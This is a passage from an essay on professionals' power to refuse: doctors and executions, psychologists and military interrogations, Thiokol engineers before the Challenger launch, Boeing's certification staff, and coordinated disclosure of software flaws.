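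California has not executed anyone since January 2006. The doctors stopped one execution, but only because a judge had required a rare skill and the state had found just two people to provide it. Lawyers and officials did more to prolong the pause. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Morales v. Hickman* describes years of further litigation, a state agency's rejection of a new one-drug procedure in December 2016, and Governor Gavin Newsom's moratorium on the death penalty in March 2019.

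### Who can punish a doctor who takes part

The AMA can expel members, and Black and Sade report that it once expelled a doctor over a lethal injection, after a confidential investigation. The doctor could still practise. Only about a fifth of American doctors belonged to the AMA at the time, so it could not expel the rest.

Each state has a medical board that can withdraw a doctor's licence, but most boards have no clear power to do so for taking part in an execution. Ty Alper, a law professor at Berkeley, reviewed the statutes and regulations of all 50 states in *The Role of State Medical Boards In Regulating Physician Participation In Executions* (2009). He found only seven death-penalty states that had written the AMA's ethics code into their own rules. Ohio and Kentucky had done it by statute, while medical board rules mentioned the code in Maryland, Mississippi, Nebraska, New Hampshire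 and Tennessee.

Even in these states, the boards had little legal basis for disciplining doctors who took part in executions. Ohio's board could enforce the AMA's code only as far as state law permitted, and state law provided for prison doctors to attend executions. Maryland's board could consider the code but did not have to follow it. Alper found that no American medical board had ever disciplined a doctor for taking part in a lethal injection.

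In January 2007, North Carolina's medical board announced that a doctor could be present at an execution, as state law required, but might face discipline for helping in any way, by word or deed. The prison department sued, and the Supreme Court of North Carolina ruled in its favor in 2009. The legislature had both created the board and written the death penalty law, so the judges would not let the board punish doctors for doing what that law provided for. Courts in California and Georgia had already rejected attempts by doctors to have colleagues disciplined for taking part in executions.

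Some legislatures protected doctors who took part in executions from discipline, without waiting for the courts. In 1994 opponents of the death penalty asked the Illinois medical board to discipline doctors who were willing to help execute the serial killer John Wayne Gacy. Illinois responded with a law that barred the board from acting, and other states copied it. At least eight states declared that lethal injection was not the practice of medicine, which put it outside a medical board's authority. Many also kept the names of execution staff secret. Emanuel and Bienen (2001), in *Physician Participation in Executions*, called for an end to this anonymity because colleagues need to know who took part before they can disapprove.

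The American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body that certifies specialists who pass its examinations, can do more than the AMA. A doctor can legally practise without its certificate, but many hospitals want one. In *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014), the board explains that it adopted the AMA's rule in February 2010 and may revoke the certificate of anyone who takes part in a lethal injection. The argument that defeated North Carolina's medical board does not apply to this board, because no legislature created it. But it still has to find out who took part, and it has no authority over surgeons, family doctors or prison physicians.

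The threat seems to have deterred at least one person. Mark Dershwitz, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Massachusetts, had for years been an expert witness for states defending their execution procedures. He stopped in 2014, after Ohio's prison agency made a public statement that could be read to mean he had advised it on drug doses, which might have endangered his certificate.

### What doctors thought of the rule

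Few doctors seem to have known about the AMA's rule around 2000. Neil Farber, a physician in Delaware, and his colleagues surveyed doctors twice. In the first survey, they asked whether it was acceptable for a doctor to perform each of eight acts that the AMA forbids and four that it allows. *Physicians' attitudes about involvement in lethal injection for capital punishment* (Farber, Davis and colleagues, 2000) reports 482 replies, a response rate of 51%. Of those who replied, 80% accepted at least one forbidden act and 34% accepted all eight. Injecting the lethal drugs was the least accepted of the forbidden acts, but 43% still approved of it.

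People often accept in others what they would not do themselves, so for the second survey the group asked doctors about their own willingness. They wrote to 1,000 randomly chosen practising doctors, and 413 answered. In *Physicians' willingness to participate in the process of lethal injection* (2001), they reported that 41% of these would perform at least one forbidden act and 25% would perform five or more. Only 3% knew of any guidelines on the subject. The Los Angeles Times' *Many Doctors Willing to Aid Executions, Poll Says* gave figures for particular acts:

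| Act | Share of respondents willing |
|---|---|
| Pronounce the prisoner dead | 36% |
| Monitor vital signs | 30% |
| Insert intravenous lines | 28% |
| Give the lethal drugs | 19% |

Doctors who supported the death penalty may have been more likely to reply. But even if every doctor who didn't reply would have refused, the roughly 78 respondents (19%) who would give the drugs are still nearly 8% of the 1,000 doctors Farber's group contacted. A state that needs one or two doctors can find them even if 92% of the profession refuses.

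The figures date from before the Morales case, which gave the rule a good deal of publicity, so they are not a reliable measure of opinion today. They show that an association can have a clear written rule for twenty years without most of the profession hearing of it. Farber and colleagues suspected that doctors felt able to take part because their peers attached no stigma to it. If so, the rule lacked the peer support that Luegenbiehl and Davis's account of engineering codes depends on.

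### Why some doctors took part

Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer who opposes doctors' participation, found 15 medical professionals who had helped with executions. Four doctors and a nurse agreed to talk to him. One of the doctors, whom he calls Dr. A, had agreed only to watch the heart monitor. But the staff turned to him when something went wrong, and before long he was putting in the intravenous lines, though nobody had asked him at the start whether he would.

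The others gave reasons they considered medical. Dr. C said that if someone he loved had to die this way, he would want the job done competently. Carlo Musso, who helped with executions in Georgia and let Gawande use his name, knew about the AMA's rule but thought following it would mean abandoning a dying person. He compared a condemned prisoner to a cancer patient, "except his cancer is a court order". In their second survey, Farber's group found that willingness to take part was associated with a sense of duty to society and approval of the death penalty.

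These doctors disagreed with the AMA on moral grounds, so telling them about the rule would not have changed their minds. Someone like Dr. A might have been easier to persuade, because he took on the work in steps, and a rule against the first step gives a person a reason to stop there.

### Are executions crueller without doctors?

David Waisel, an anaesthesiologist in Boston, argued in 2007 that if a state is going to execute people anyway, keeping skilled doctors away makes a botched execution more likely. He saw little evidence for the usual fears that doctors who took part would lose their compassion or that patients would stop trusting the profession. Alper agreed that doctors could reduce suffering, and thought medical boards should hesitate to punish a doctor for trying, even where the boards had the power to do so.

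Zivot (2012), in *The absence of cruelty is not the presence of humanness*, argues that the death penalty needs no improvement from doctors if it is not cruel, and that doctors have no mandate to fix it if it is. Their duty to relieve suffering applies to patients, and a prisoner being executed is not a patient. Boehnlein (2013), in *Should Physicians Participate in State-Ordered Executions?*, adds that the comparison with end-of-life care fails because the prisoner has not consented.

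Zivot's dilemma shows that doctors have no duty to help, but it does not show that helping is wrong. An off-duty doctor who stops at a road accident has no patient there either, and people are glad she stopped. His better argument is that nobody can check whether the doctor reduced the prisoner's suffering, because witnesses can see only that the prisoner looks calm, and a paralysed man looks calm whatever he feels. The doctor's presence may reassure the public more than it helps the prisoner.

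A doctor's presence also does not guarantee competence. Black and Sade describe a doctor who had carried out many executions in Missouri. He admitted in court that he was dyslexic and sometimes confused the names of drugs, and he varied the doses without always recording them. William Loskota, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that without a brain monitor even a specialist could only guess how conscious a prisoner was.

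States could remove most of the danger themselves by giving a single large dose of anaesthetic, with no paralysing drug or potassium, as Ohio did from late 2009. Waisel's argument is therefore strongest where a state insists on all three drugs. It still partly applies elsewhere, because staff have to get a needle into a vein. In Georgia, a doctor once inserted a line into a large central vein after nurses had failed to find a usable one.

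The AMA's rule can hurt a prisoner directly. Russell Bucklew, on death row in Missouri, had a rare disease that filled his head and neck with blood-filled tumours, and he feared that he would choke on his own blood during a lethal injection. He asked for lethal gas instead, but to win he had to show that it would be significantly less painful. His medical expert, Joel Zivot, declined to compare the two methods, and the AMA told the Supreme Court that such testimony would count as taking part in an execution, as Henry recounts in *AMA to Supreme Court*. In 2019 the justices ruled against Bucklew, five to four, because he had not proved the difference. They did not mention the AMA's brief, and Missouri executed him by lethal injection that October. Another expert's evidence might not have spared him the injection, but the rule discouraged doctors from offering any.

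### Executions without willing doctors

Doctors' refusal can block executions for as long as a court requires a doctor to take part. In 2006 a federal judge ordered Missouri to use an anaesthesiologist in executions, and officials wrote to nearly 300 without finding one who was willing. But in 2007 an appeals court upheld the state's revised procedure without requiring an anaesthesiologist, and Missouri resumed executions in 2009.

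The US Supreme Court made it easier for other states to execute prisoners without specialists when it approved Kentucky's procedure in *Baze v. Rees* (2008). Under that procedure, a technician who normally drew blood and an emergency medical worker inserted the intravenous lines. In a separate opinion, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that courts should not require an anaesthesiologist, partly because professional ethics kept anaesthesiologists from taking part.

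Emanuel and Bienen had already described prisons turning to nurses and trained technicians as doctors declined to take part. The national associations for nurses and for emergency medical technicians also oppose participation, but a prison needs only a few people and can train some of its own. Many states also kept using doctors. Black and Sade counted 17 states that required a doctor to take part and 18 that allowed it.

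Drug manufacturers caused the states more difficulty than doctors did, because states had thousands of doctors to choose from but very few suppliers. Hospira, the only American maker of sodium thiopental, stopped production in January 2011 rather than see the drug used in executions. At the end of that year the European Union restricted exports of drugs that prisons could use for lethal injection. States responded by postponing executions, changing drugs, buying from small pharmacies and passing laws to keep the sellers' names secret.

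Some states turned to methods that don't require drugs or access to a vein. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024, on a man it had failed to execute by injection in 2022. In February 2024, staff in Idaho tried eight times to insert an intravenous line into Thomas Creech before giving up. The legislature then made the firing squad the state's main method from July 2026.

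The United States executed 47 people in 2025, up from 11 in 2021 and the most since 2009. Florida executed 19 of them. Five of the 47 died by nitrogen gas and three by firing squad. The AMA has had a rule against doctors taking part in executions for more than forty years, but the number of people a state executes depends on politics, and a shortage of doctors affects mainly the method and timing.

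### Laws that protect people who refuse

Doctors lose little by refusing to help with an execution, and those in private practice lose only the fee. Gawande notes that states recognise the right of doctors and nurses to refuse, including those who work for prisons. Since 1994, federal law has allowed prison employees and contractors to refuse to attend or take part in a federal execution if doing so would violate their moral or religious convictions.

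Congress gives medical staff wider protection when they decline other procedures. It passed the first of the Church Amendments, named after Senator Frank Church, in 1973, a few months after the Supreme Court held in *Roe v. Wade* that the Constitution protected a right to abortion. The amendments bar hospitals that receive certain federal health funds from dismissing, demoting or otherwise penalising a clinician who refuses on religious or moral grounds to help with an abortion or a sterilisation. They also protect clinicians who have lawfully performed these procedures.

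In 1974 Congress extended the idea to research. An institution that receives federal money for biomedical or behavioural research may not punish staff for refusing, on grounds of conscience, to take part in any lawful health service or research activity. Staff who refuse do not have to show that the work is dangerous or that a professional code forbids it, so their case is easier to make than Pierce's was in New Jersey.

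Enforcing the right is harder. Catherina Cenzon-DeCarlo, a nurse at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, said her managers threatened in 2009 to discipline her unless she assisted in a late abortion. She sued under the Church Amendments, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that they did not allow individuals to sue, so she could not use them to claim compensation. She could still complain to the US health department, which can investigate a hospital and take away its funding.

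The AMA asks every doctor to refuse, whereas Congress, in its conscience laws, left each clinician to decide and assumed that patients could find somebody else. That assumption fails if enough clinicians refuse. Italy has allowed conscientious objection to abortion since 1978, and nearly two thirds of its gynaecologists were objectors in the early 2020s. Abortion remains legal and available there, but some women have to travel to another town or region to get one.

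### The psychologists' association and military interrogations

Doctors' associations kept their rule on executions even though many states wanted doctors to take part. The American Psychological Association responded differently to pressure from the US military, a large employer of psychologists. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, psychologists advised military interrogators at Guantánamo Bay, the US base in Cuba where the government held terrorism suspects. In 2005 the association set up a task force on the ethics of this work. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies. The task force condemned torture but concluded that psychologists could properly help with interrogations, and should help to keep them safe, legal, ethical and effective.

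Critics inside the profession said for years that the association had written its policy to please the Pentagon. In late 2014, after the journalist James Risen published similar allegations, its board hired David Hoffman, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor, to investigate. In his July 2015 report, Hoffman concluded that the association's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, and other officials had worked closely with Defense Department officials on the wording, so that the association's guidelines would restrict military psychologists no more than the Pentagon's own rules did. He also concluded that the association's officials had avoided finding out whether interrogators were abusing prisoners, although they had good reason to suspect it.

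Hoffman thought their main motive was to win favour with the Defense Department, which employed many psychologists and funded much of their research. He also found that the ethics office had mishandled complaints against prominent national security psychologists to protect them. Several of the people he criticised rejected his conclusions and sued for defamation, arguing among other things that the Pentagon's rules already prohibited abuse when the task force met.

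In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association and the AMA both said that their members should not take part directly in interrogations, a stricter rule than psychologists had at the time. The Pentagon then said that it would try to use psychologists instead of psychiatrists as advisers. The psychiatrists' clear, public refusal shifted the work to the profession with the looser rule.

Members of the psychologists' association eventually forced a change. In a 2008 referendum, 59% of voters chose to bar psychologists from places that held people in violation of international law, unless they worked for the prisoners or for an independent group. The officials in charge did little to carry out the result. A month after Hoffman's report, the association's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from national security interrogations, and by the end of 2015 the military had sharply cut back psychologists'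 work with prisoners at Guantánamo.

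## Engineers and the Challenger launch

Some kinds of engineering work cannot legally proceed without a licensed engineer's signature, so an engineer can hold up the work by refusing to sign. Most American engineers never have this power. The engineers who worked on the space shuttle's boosters did not have it on 27 January 1986, when they recommended against launching *Challenger* in freezing weather. NASA launched it the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

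### The engineer's seal

The first duty in NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* is to hold public safety paramount. The code also requires engineers to act as faithful agents of their employers, but "paramount" means that safety takes priority when the two duties conflict. An engineer must refuse to sign or seal substandard plans and, if the client insists, must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

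The seal is a stamp with the engineer's name and licence number. American states license engineers, usually after examinations and several years of experience, and a city will generally not permit a large building until a licensed engineer has sealed the structural drawings. An engineer who thinks a beam is too thin can therefore refuse to seal her drawings, and nobody can then lawfully start building from them, even if she hasn't persuaded the developer.

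The developer can look for another engineer, but the code makes substitution harder. Engineers may seal only plans prepared under their own direction and control, so a replacement cannot just stamp the first engineer's drawings. A state board can also take away the licence of anyone who seals a dangerous design, so the replacement has the same reason to refuse. These rules work best when a design plainly breaks a standard. If the design is merely doubtful, the developer may well find a licensed engineer who honestly thinks it is acceptable.

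### The industrial exemption

Every state exempts some engineers from licensing. The most important exemption, usually called the industrial exemption, covers people who work on their own employer's products or premises. According to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers, full-time employees of a private company can do engineering work without a licence if they do it only for that company. In 1978 about 30% of the roughly one million practising engineers in the United States had a licence.

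According to Bracken, writing for Florida's licensing board, industry originally argued that the public did not need engineers to be licensed if their firm took responsibility for their work and was liable for their negligence. Engineers still disagree about this. NSPE (2014) wanted states to phase out the exemption for engineers whose work affects public safety. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, supported keeping it, arguing that licensing these engineers would not further improve public welfare. ASME also complained that the requirements for keeping a licence differ between states, which is awkward for a company with plants in several of them.

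Liability gives a company a strong reason to be careful, but an engineer can refuse to seal a design before an accident happens, while a court awards damages afterwards. The exemption also has the odd result that an engineer needs a licence to design a footbridge for a town but usually not to design a rocket for her employer.

Morton Thiokol was a manufacturer that made the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters in Utah. NASA is a federal agency, and NSPE notes that state licensing laws do not generally bind federal employees. NASA asked its contractors to certify in writing that their hardware was ready to fly, but the person who signed did so as a company officer, with no licence at stake.

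### The O-rings

Most of the evidence about the launch comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986. It is better known as the Rogers Commission, after its chairman, former secretary of state William Rogers.

Thiokol built each booster in segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 millimetres thick, ran around each joint between segments and kept the burning gas inside. When the booster ignited, the pressure bent the metal and widened the gap in the joint. The primary O-ring had to slide across its groove and fill the gap within a fraction of a second. If it moved too slowly, hot gas could get past it and burn the rubber. The secondary O-ring was a backup, but it might not seal either once the metal had bent. From December 1982 NASA therefore classed the joint as a part that had no reliable backup and whose failure could destroy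 the shuttle.

Cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the joint, compared a warm O-ring to a sponge being pushed into a crack and a cold one to a brick. His main evidence came from a January 1985 flight, after which engineers found jet-black soot behind almost a third of a primary O-ring's circumference. That July he sent a memo to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, warning that a joint failure could kill people.

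Other evidence pointed the other way:

| Test or flight | Temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flight, January 1985 | 53°F (12°C) | Worst leak of soot past the primary O-ring |
| Flight, October 1985 | 75°F (24°C) | Second-worst leak, with less soot |
| Booster fired on the ground | 36°F (2°C) | No leak |
| Laboratory tests with cold gas | 30°F (−1°C) | O-rings sealed |

Allan McDonald, who directed the booster motor project at Thiokol, thought the ground firing proved little. Hot gas reached the O-rings through holes in a layer of putty, and technicians had filled those holes by hand before ground tests.

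### The evening of 27 January 1986

NASA had postponed the launch to the next morning because of high winds, and forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C). A Thiokol manager in Utah, Robert Ebeling, called the engineers together and telephoned McDonald, who was representing the company at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. McDonald told Ebeling that the engineers, not the programme's managers, should make the decision and should recommend a specific temperature.

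At 8:45 pm Florida time, Thiokol's engineers began presenting their evidence by telephone to NASA officials in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Lund recommended not launching while the O-rings were colder than 53°F. That was the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and the engineers did not know whether the O-rings would fail below it.

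George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before launch and asked whether it expected NASA to wait until April. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the motors were qualified for 40°F to 90°F. McDonald pointed out that 26°F was below that range too. Mulloy replied that the lower limit applied to the fuel, which would be at 55°F. McDonald thought this was ridiculous, because such a large mass of fuel would barely cool, however cold the night was.

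But Hardy also said that he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection, and Joseph Kilminster, the vice president in charge of Thiokol's booster programmes, declined to recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. The launch would probably not have gone ahead if Thiokol had kept to that position.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room in Utah, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision. At about 11 pm Kilminster told NASA that the temperature evidence was inconclusive and that Thiokol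 recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Lund later tried to explain to the commission why he had changed his mind. In earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to show that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he found himself trying to prove that they would fail, and he could not. Nobody could have proved it, since several joints had leaked on earlier flights without failing, and Boisjoly had no figure to give when NASA asked him to quantify his concern.

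The engineers did have better evidence than they used. Both sides compared only the flights with O-ring damage, and those had happened in both warm and cool weather. When the commission included the flights without damage, the pattern was clear. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

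C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626, or about 1 in 300.

This figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence because its dividing line was chosen after the event. NASA would still have found it much harder to dismiss than a description of soot.

### The signature

Hardy wanted the new recommendation in writing. In notes written after the accident and published with the hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), McDonald recalled telling Mulloy that he would not sign it and that it would have to come from the plant in Utah. Kilminster, McDonald's immediate supervisor, signed it instead and faxed it to Florida before midnight. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature and that Kilminster signed all such documents. McDonald may therefore have refused to give a signature that nobody had formally required.

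McDonald's refusal did not delay the launch. While he waited for the fax, he kept arguing for a postponement, giving three reasons: the O-rings, the ice on the launch pad, and a storm that was keeping the booster recovery ships away from the area. The NASA officials told him that these were not his problems but that they would pass them on. Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, and discussed the ships and the ice. They didn't mention the O-rings, but McDonald, who missed part of the call while he was at the fax machine, assumed that they had.

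The officials with the final say over the launch therefore never learned that Thiokol had objected. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the commission that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. *Challenger* took off at 11:38 am, when the temperature was about 36°F. Hot gas burned through a joint in the right booster, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight.

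Kilminster could easily replace McDonald because he was signing for the company. Under the rules for sealing drawings, a manager who had not directed the technical work could not have signed for it. Thiokol would have needed the signature of Lund, who was in charge of the engineers and had presented their recommendation an hour or two earlier. Lund might still have given way, but his duties as a licensed engineer would have applied even when he was asked to think as a manager, and he would have been risking his career on a judgment he had just argued against.

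The engineers also took a narrow view of what they were entitled to do. Boisjoly told the commission that managers had the right to listen to an engineer and then decide, so he saw no point in going further once they had. Under the NSPE code, the engineers should have warned an appropriate authority once they were overruled, but nobody in Utah called Aldrich or Thomas.

### What happened to McDonald and Boisjoly

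McDonald spoke out less than two weeks after the accident, at a closed hearing of the commission. A NASA official had just said that Thiokol had some concerns but approved the launch. McDonald raised his hand from the back of the room and said that the company had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F (KPBS, 2021). Rogers asked him to come down to the front and repeat it. Boisjoly also testified and gave the commission his memos.

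Thiokol then moved both men away from their previous responsibilities. Rogers publicly criticised the company, and members of Congress threatened its future NASA contracts. Thiokol gave McDonald his authority back and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. He stayed with the company until he retired in 2001.

Boisjoly's colleagues at Thiokol shunned him, and he went on sick leave with severe stress in the summer of 1986 and did not return. He sued the company and lost. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for scientific freedom and responsibility. He spent much of the rest of his life lecturing to engineers about the launch, and died in 2012.

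Both men had told the truth to a presidential commission in a case that drew national attention, and McDonald still needed help from Congress to get his job back. An engineer who objects to a launch that then goes well does not get that attention.

### Two explanations of the launch

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". On this explanation, the managers knowingly took a risk for the sake of business. Mulloy had complained that a 53°F limit would make it impossible to fly 24 times a year. Thiokol also had a contract at stake, and McDonald testified that he had been at Marshall negotiating it the week before the launch. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had influenced him much, and he and Lund remembered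 a calm discussion of the technical facts.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed with the commission in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find managers breaking the rules but concluded that they had mostly followed them. In her view, the mistake had developed over several years through a process she called the normalisation of deviance. The designers had not expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. When it damaged one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers studied the damage, decided that the ring could lose more rubber than that and still seal, and declared the risk acceptable. They judged the next damaged ring against what they had already accepted. Each decision was reasonable given the one before, and by 1985 both NASA and Thiokol regarded some damage as normal.

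Much of the commission's own evidence supports her. In July 1985 Mulloy formally restricted launches because of O-ring damage, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Aldrich found that the booster project had stopped recording the damage as an anomaly, so it did not trigger the usual review. Even Boisjoly's charts that evening included his reasons for having been comfortable flying in warmer weather. The managers defended the launch partly by saying that an O-ring could survive three times the worst damage seen so far. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, thought this misused the idea of a safety margin. He argued that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through when it was not supposed to crack at all, the design has already failed.

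Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the half hour in Utah when Morton Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation not to launch. By then, the engineers had warned that something was different, and their vice president had agreed with them. He changed his mind only after NASA, the company's customer, objected. But Vaughan's account does explain why the warning sounded weak to the people who heard it. After 24 successful flights, NASA expected quantitative evidence from anyone who wanted to stop the next one.

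The two explanations call for different norms. If managers knowingly sacrifice safety to meet a schedule, engineers need the power to refuse and protection when they do. But engineers refuse only work that looks wrong to them, and if Vaughan is right, most of the dangerous decisions at Thiokol and NASA looked routine. The best time to refuse was in 1981 or 1985, when no countdown was running, and hardly anyone saw a reason to. To prevent such decisions, a norm would have to set limits before the results come in, require someone outside the project to approve every exception, and let people stop work because of a doubt they cannot yet quantify.

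### Independent engineers at NASA

NASA set up a new safety office after *Challenger*, but the same pattern returned. Foam insulation often broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch, and because this had never caused a disaster, managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in the wing of *Columbia*, which broke up as it returned to Earth, killing seven more astronauts. The accident board, which Vaughan advised, recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to waive technical requirements, so under such a system Mulloy could not have waived his own restriction six times.

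NASA adopted a version of this. Engineering and safety officials outside each project's chain of command now have to agree to exceptions, and anyone who dissents can take the disagreement to the head of the agency. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to declare the shuttle *Discovery* ready to fly because of the foam. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA and was responsible for the launch, heard their objection and had to answer for overruling it. They did not appeal, because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if the foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went safely.

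### Stop-work authority

Many industrial companies give a narrower power to far more people. Under a stop-work policy, any worker who sees an immediate danger may halt a job, and managers may not punish them even if the danger turns out not to be real. Since 2013, US regulations have required such a policy on offshore oil and gas platforms. (Some countries also give employees a legal right to refuse dangerous work.)

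The policy suits hazards that a worker can see, such as a frayed cable or a leaking valve. It is less useful when the evidence is ambiguous and stopping is very expensive. Workers on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig already had the authority to stop work in April 2010, but nobody used it in time to prevent the blowout that killed 11 of them.

### The Boeing employees who certify aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few staff to check every detail of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. Boeing has more than a thousand of these employees. It pays their salaries, but they must act independently of the company when they do this work. Like an engineer with a seal, they can refuse an approval that the company needs.

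In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed because of a badly designed flight-control system, killing 346 people. Fortune (2024) reports that critics in Congress said managers had put undue pressure on employees to approve work for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by a House committee, 39% of the certification staff who replied had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

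Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act made it illegal for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large airliners to interfere with certification staff by threatening them, berating them or giving them conflicting duties. The FAA can fine the supervisor personally. It must also approve each new member of the certification staff, so a company can no longer fill the group with people it expects to be agreeable.

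Staff were still reporting pressure the following year. Levin reports in *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* that 35% of those the FAA questioned between May and July 2021 raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. That was only about eleven people, since the FAA questioned 32 out of roughly 1,400, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. Their accounts are more informative than the percentage. Some said that managers went "shopping" for a cooperative inspector, The Tico Times reported. If a manager can ask another inspector after one refuses, the refusal has no more effect than McDonald's did.

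In a larger survey that Boeing backed, many of the certification staff felt less pressure than in the past, but nearly 25% still feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns, Broderick reports in *Survey Flags Concerns Within Boeing's FAA Designees*. Boeing did not release the full results, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*. These surveys asked different groups different questions, so the figures of 39%, 35% and 25% cannot be read as a trend.

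The most thorough evidence comes from an expert panel created by the 2020 law. Its members interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, found that Boeing had made interference and retaliation harder by separating the management of the certification staff from the design engineers and business units. Retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings used for temporary layoffs. The managers who set an employee's pay might also investigate that employee's safety report.

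Employees outside the certification staff also felt pressure to meet the schedule. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) found that only 47% of Boeing employees surveyed in May 2024 agreed that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing about $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification staff to approve a 737 MAX so that it could be delivered on time, although the staff member had decided that it did not meet the standards. The law against interference had been in force for more than two and a half years by then. Later the same month, the FAA said that Boeing had improved enough to resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, a job the agency had taken away from it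 after the crashes. Boeing and the FAA's own inspectors would issue the certificates in alternating weeks.

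## Security researchers and the disclosure of flaws

Security researchers look for flaws in software that would let an attacker steal data or take over a computer. They need no licence, and many have no connection with the company whose software they examine. Unlike the engineers at Thiokol, they can make a danger public without persuading a manager first. Over about thirty years they have developed a norm called coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) about a flaw and publishes it after a fixed time.

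### One flaw in Windows

On 23 July 2026, Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws, reported a flaw in Windows to Microsoft. If the team had published it that day, users would have had a warning but no patch (corrected code that removes the flaw), and attackers would have had a description of the weakness. If the team had told only Microsoft and set no deadline, Microsoft could have put off the repair indefinitely, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it in the meantime.

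Google's Project Zero gave Microsoft 90 days, until 21 October, to patch the flaw. Microsoft released a patch on 11 August, 19 days after the report, according to *Reporting Transparency*, Project Zero's public list of its reports. Under the team's rules, users then had 30 days to install the patch before the team published the technical details.

The case for a deadline depends on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 1% chance of finding it in any given week. Over 13 weeks, roughly the length of Project Zero's deadline, their chance is 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%. Over 26 weeks it is about 23%. Because this risk grows with time, a researcher cannot protect users just by keeping quiet. The likelihood that somebody else will find the flaw is the main reason for the norm, whereas in the earlier cases substitution made refusal less effective.

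### From a mailing list to a deadline

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled reports of flaws since 1988. At first it generally waited for vendors to produce a patch before publishing. Some researchers thought this let vendors ignore them, and from 1993 they posted flaws on a public mailing list called Bugtraq, often with an exploit, code that shows how to use the flaw. They called this full disclosure and argued that vendors repaired flaws only when embarrassed, and that people who ran vulnerable computers had a right to know. Vendors replied that criminals read the list too. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy".

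CERT/CC announced a compromise on the Bugtraq mailing list (CERT/CC, 2000). From 9 October 2000, it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It allowed exceptions, for example when attackers were already using the flaw. It would continue to withhold exploits, Government Technology reported. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the limit at 45 days.

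Google's researchers took longer to adopt a deadline. For more than a decade they let vendors choose when to disclose a flaw, and Google Project Zero (2019) recalls that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Project Zero started in 2014 with a 90-day deadline. That December it published a flaw in Windows 8.1 before Microsoft had a patch. *Google gives developers more time to fix security flaws* reports Microsoft's complaint that this was "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'".

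The complaint had some force, because a vendor that releases patches once a month can miss a deadline by two days. Google added a grace period in February 2015 and has adjusted the rules several times since:

| Year | Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Up to 14 extra days if a patch is nearly ready | Patches due just after the deadline |
| 2020 | Details stay private for the full 90 days, even after an early patch | Hasty repairs, and users who had not yet installed them |
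| 2021 | Details come out 30 days after a patch that meets the deadline | Vendors had less reason to finish early under the 2020 rule |
| 2025 | The team announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw, without technical details | Device makers slow to pass on their suppliers' patches |

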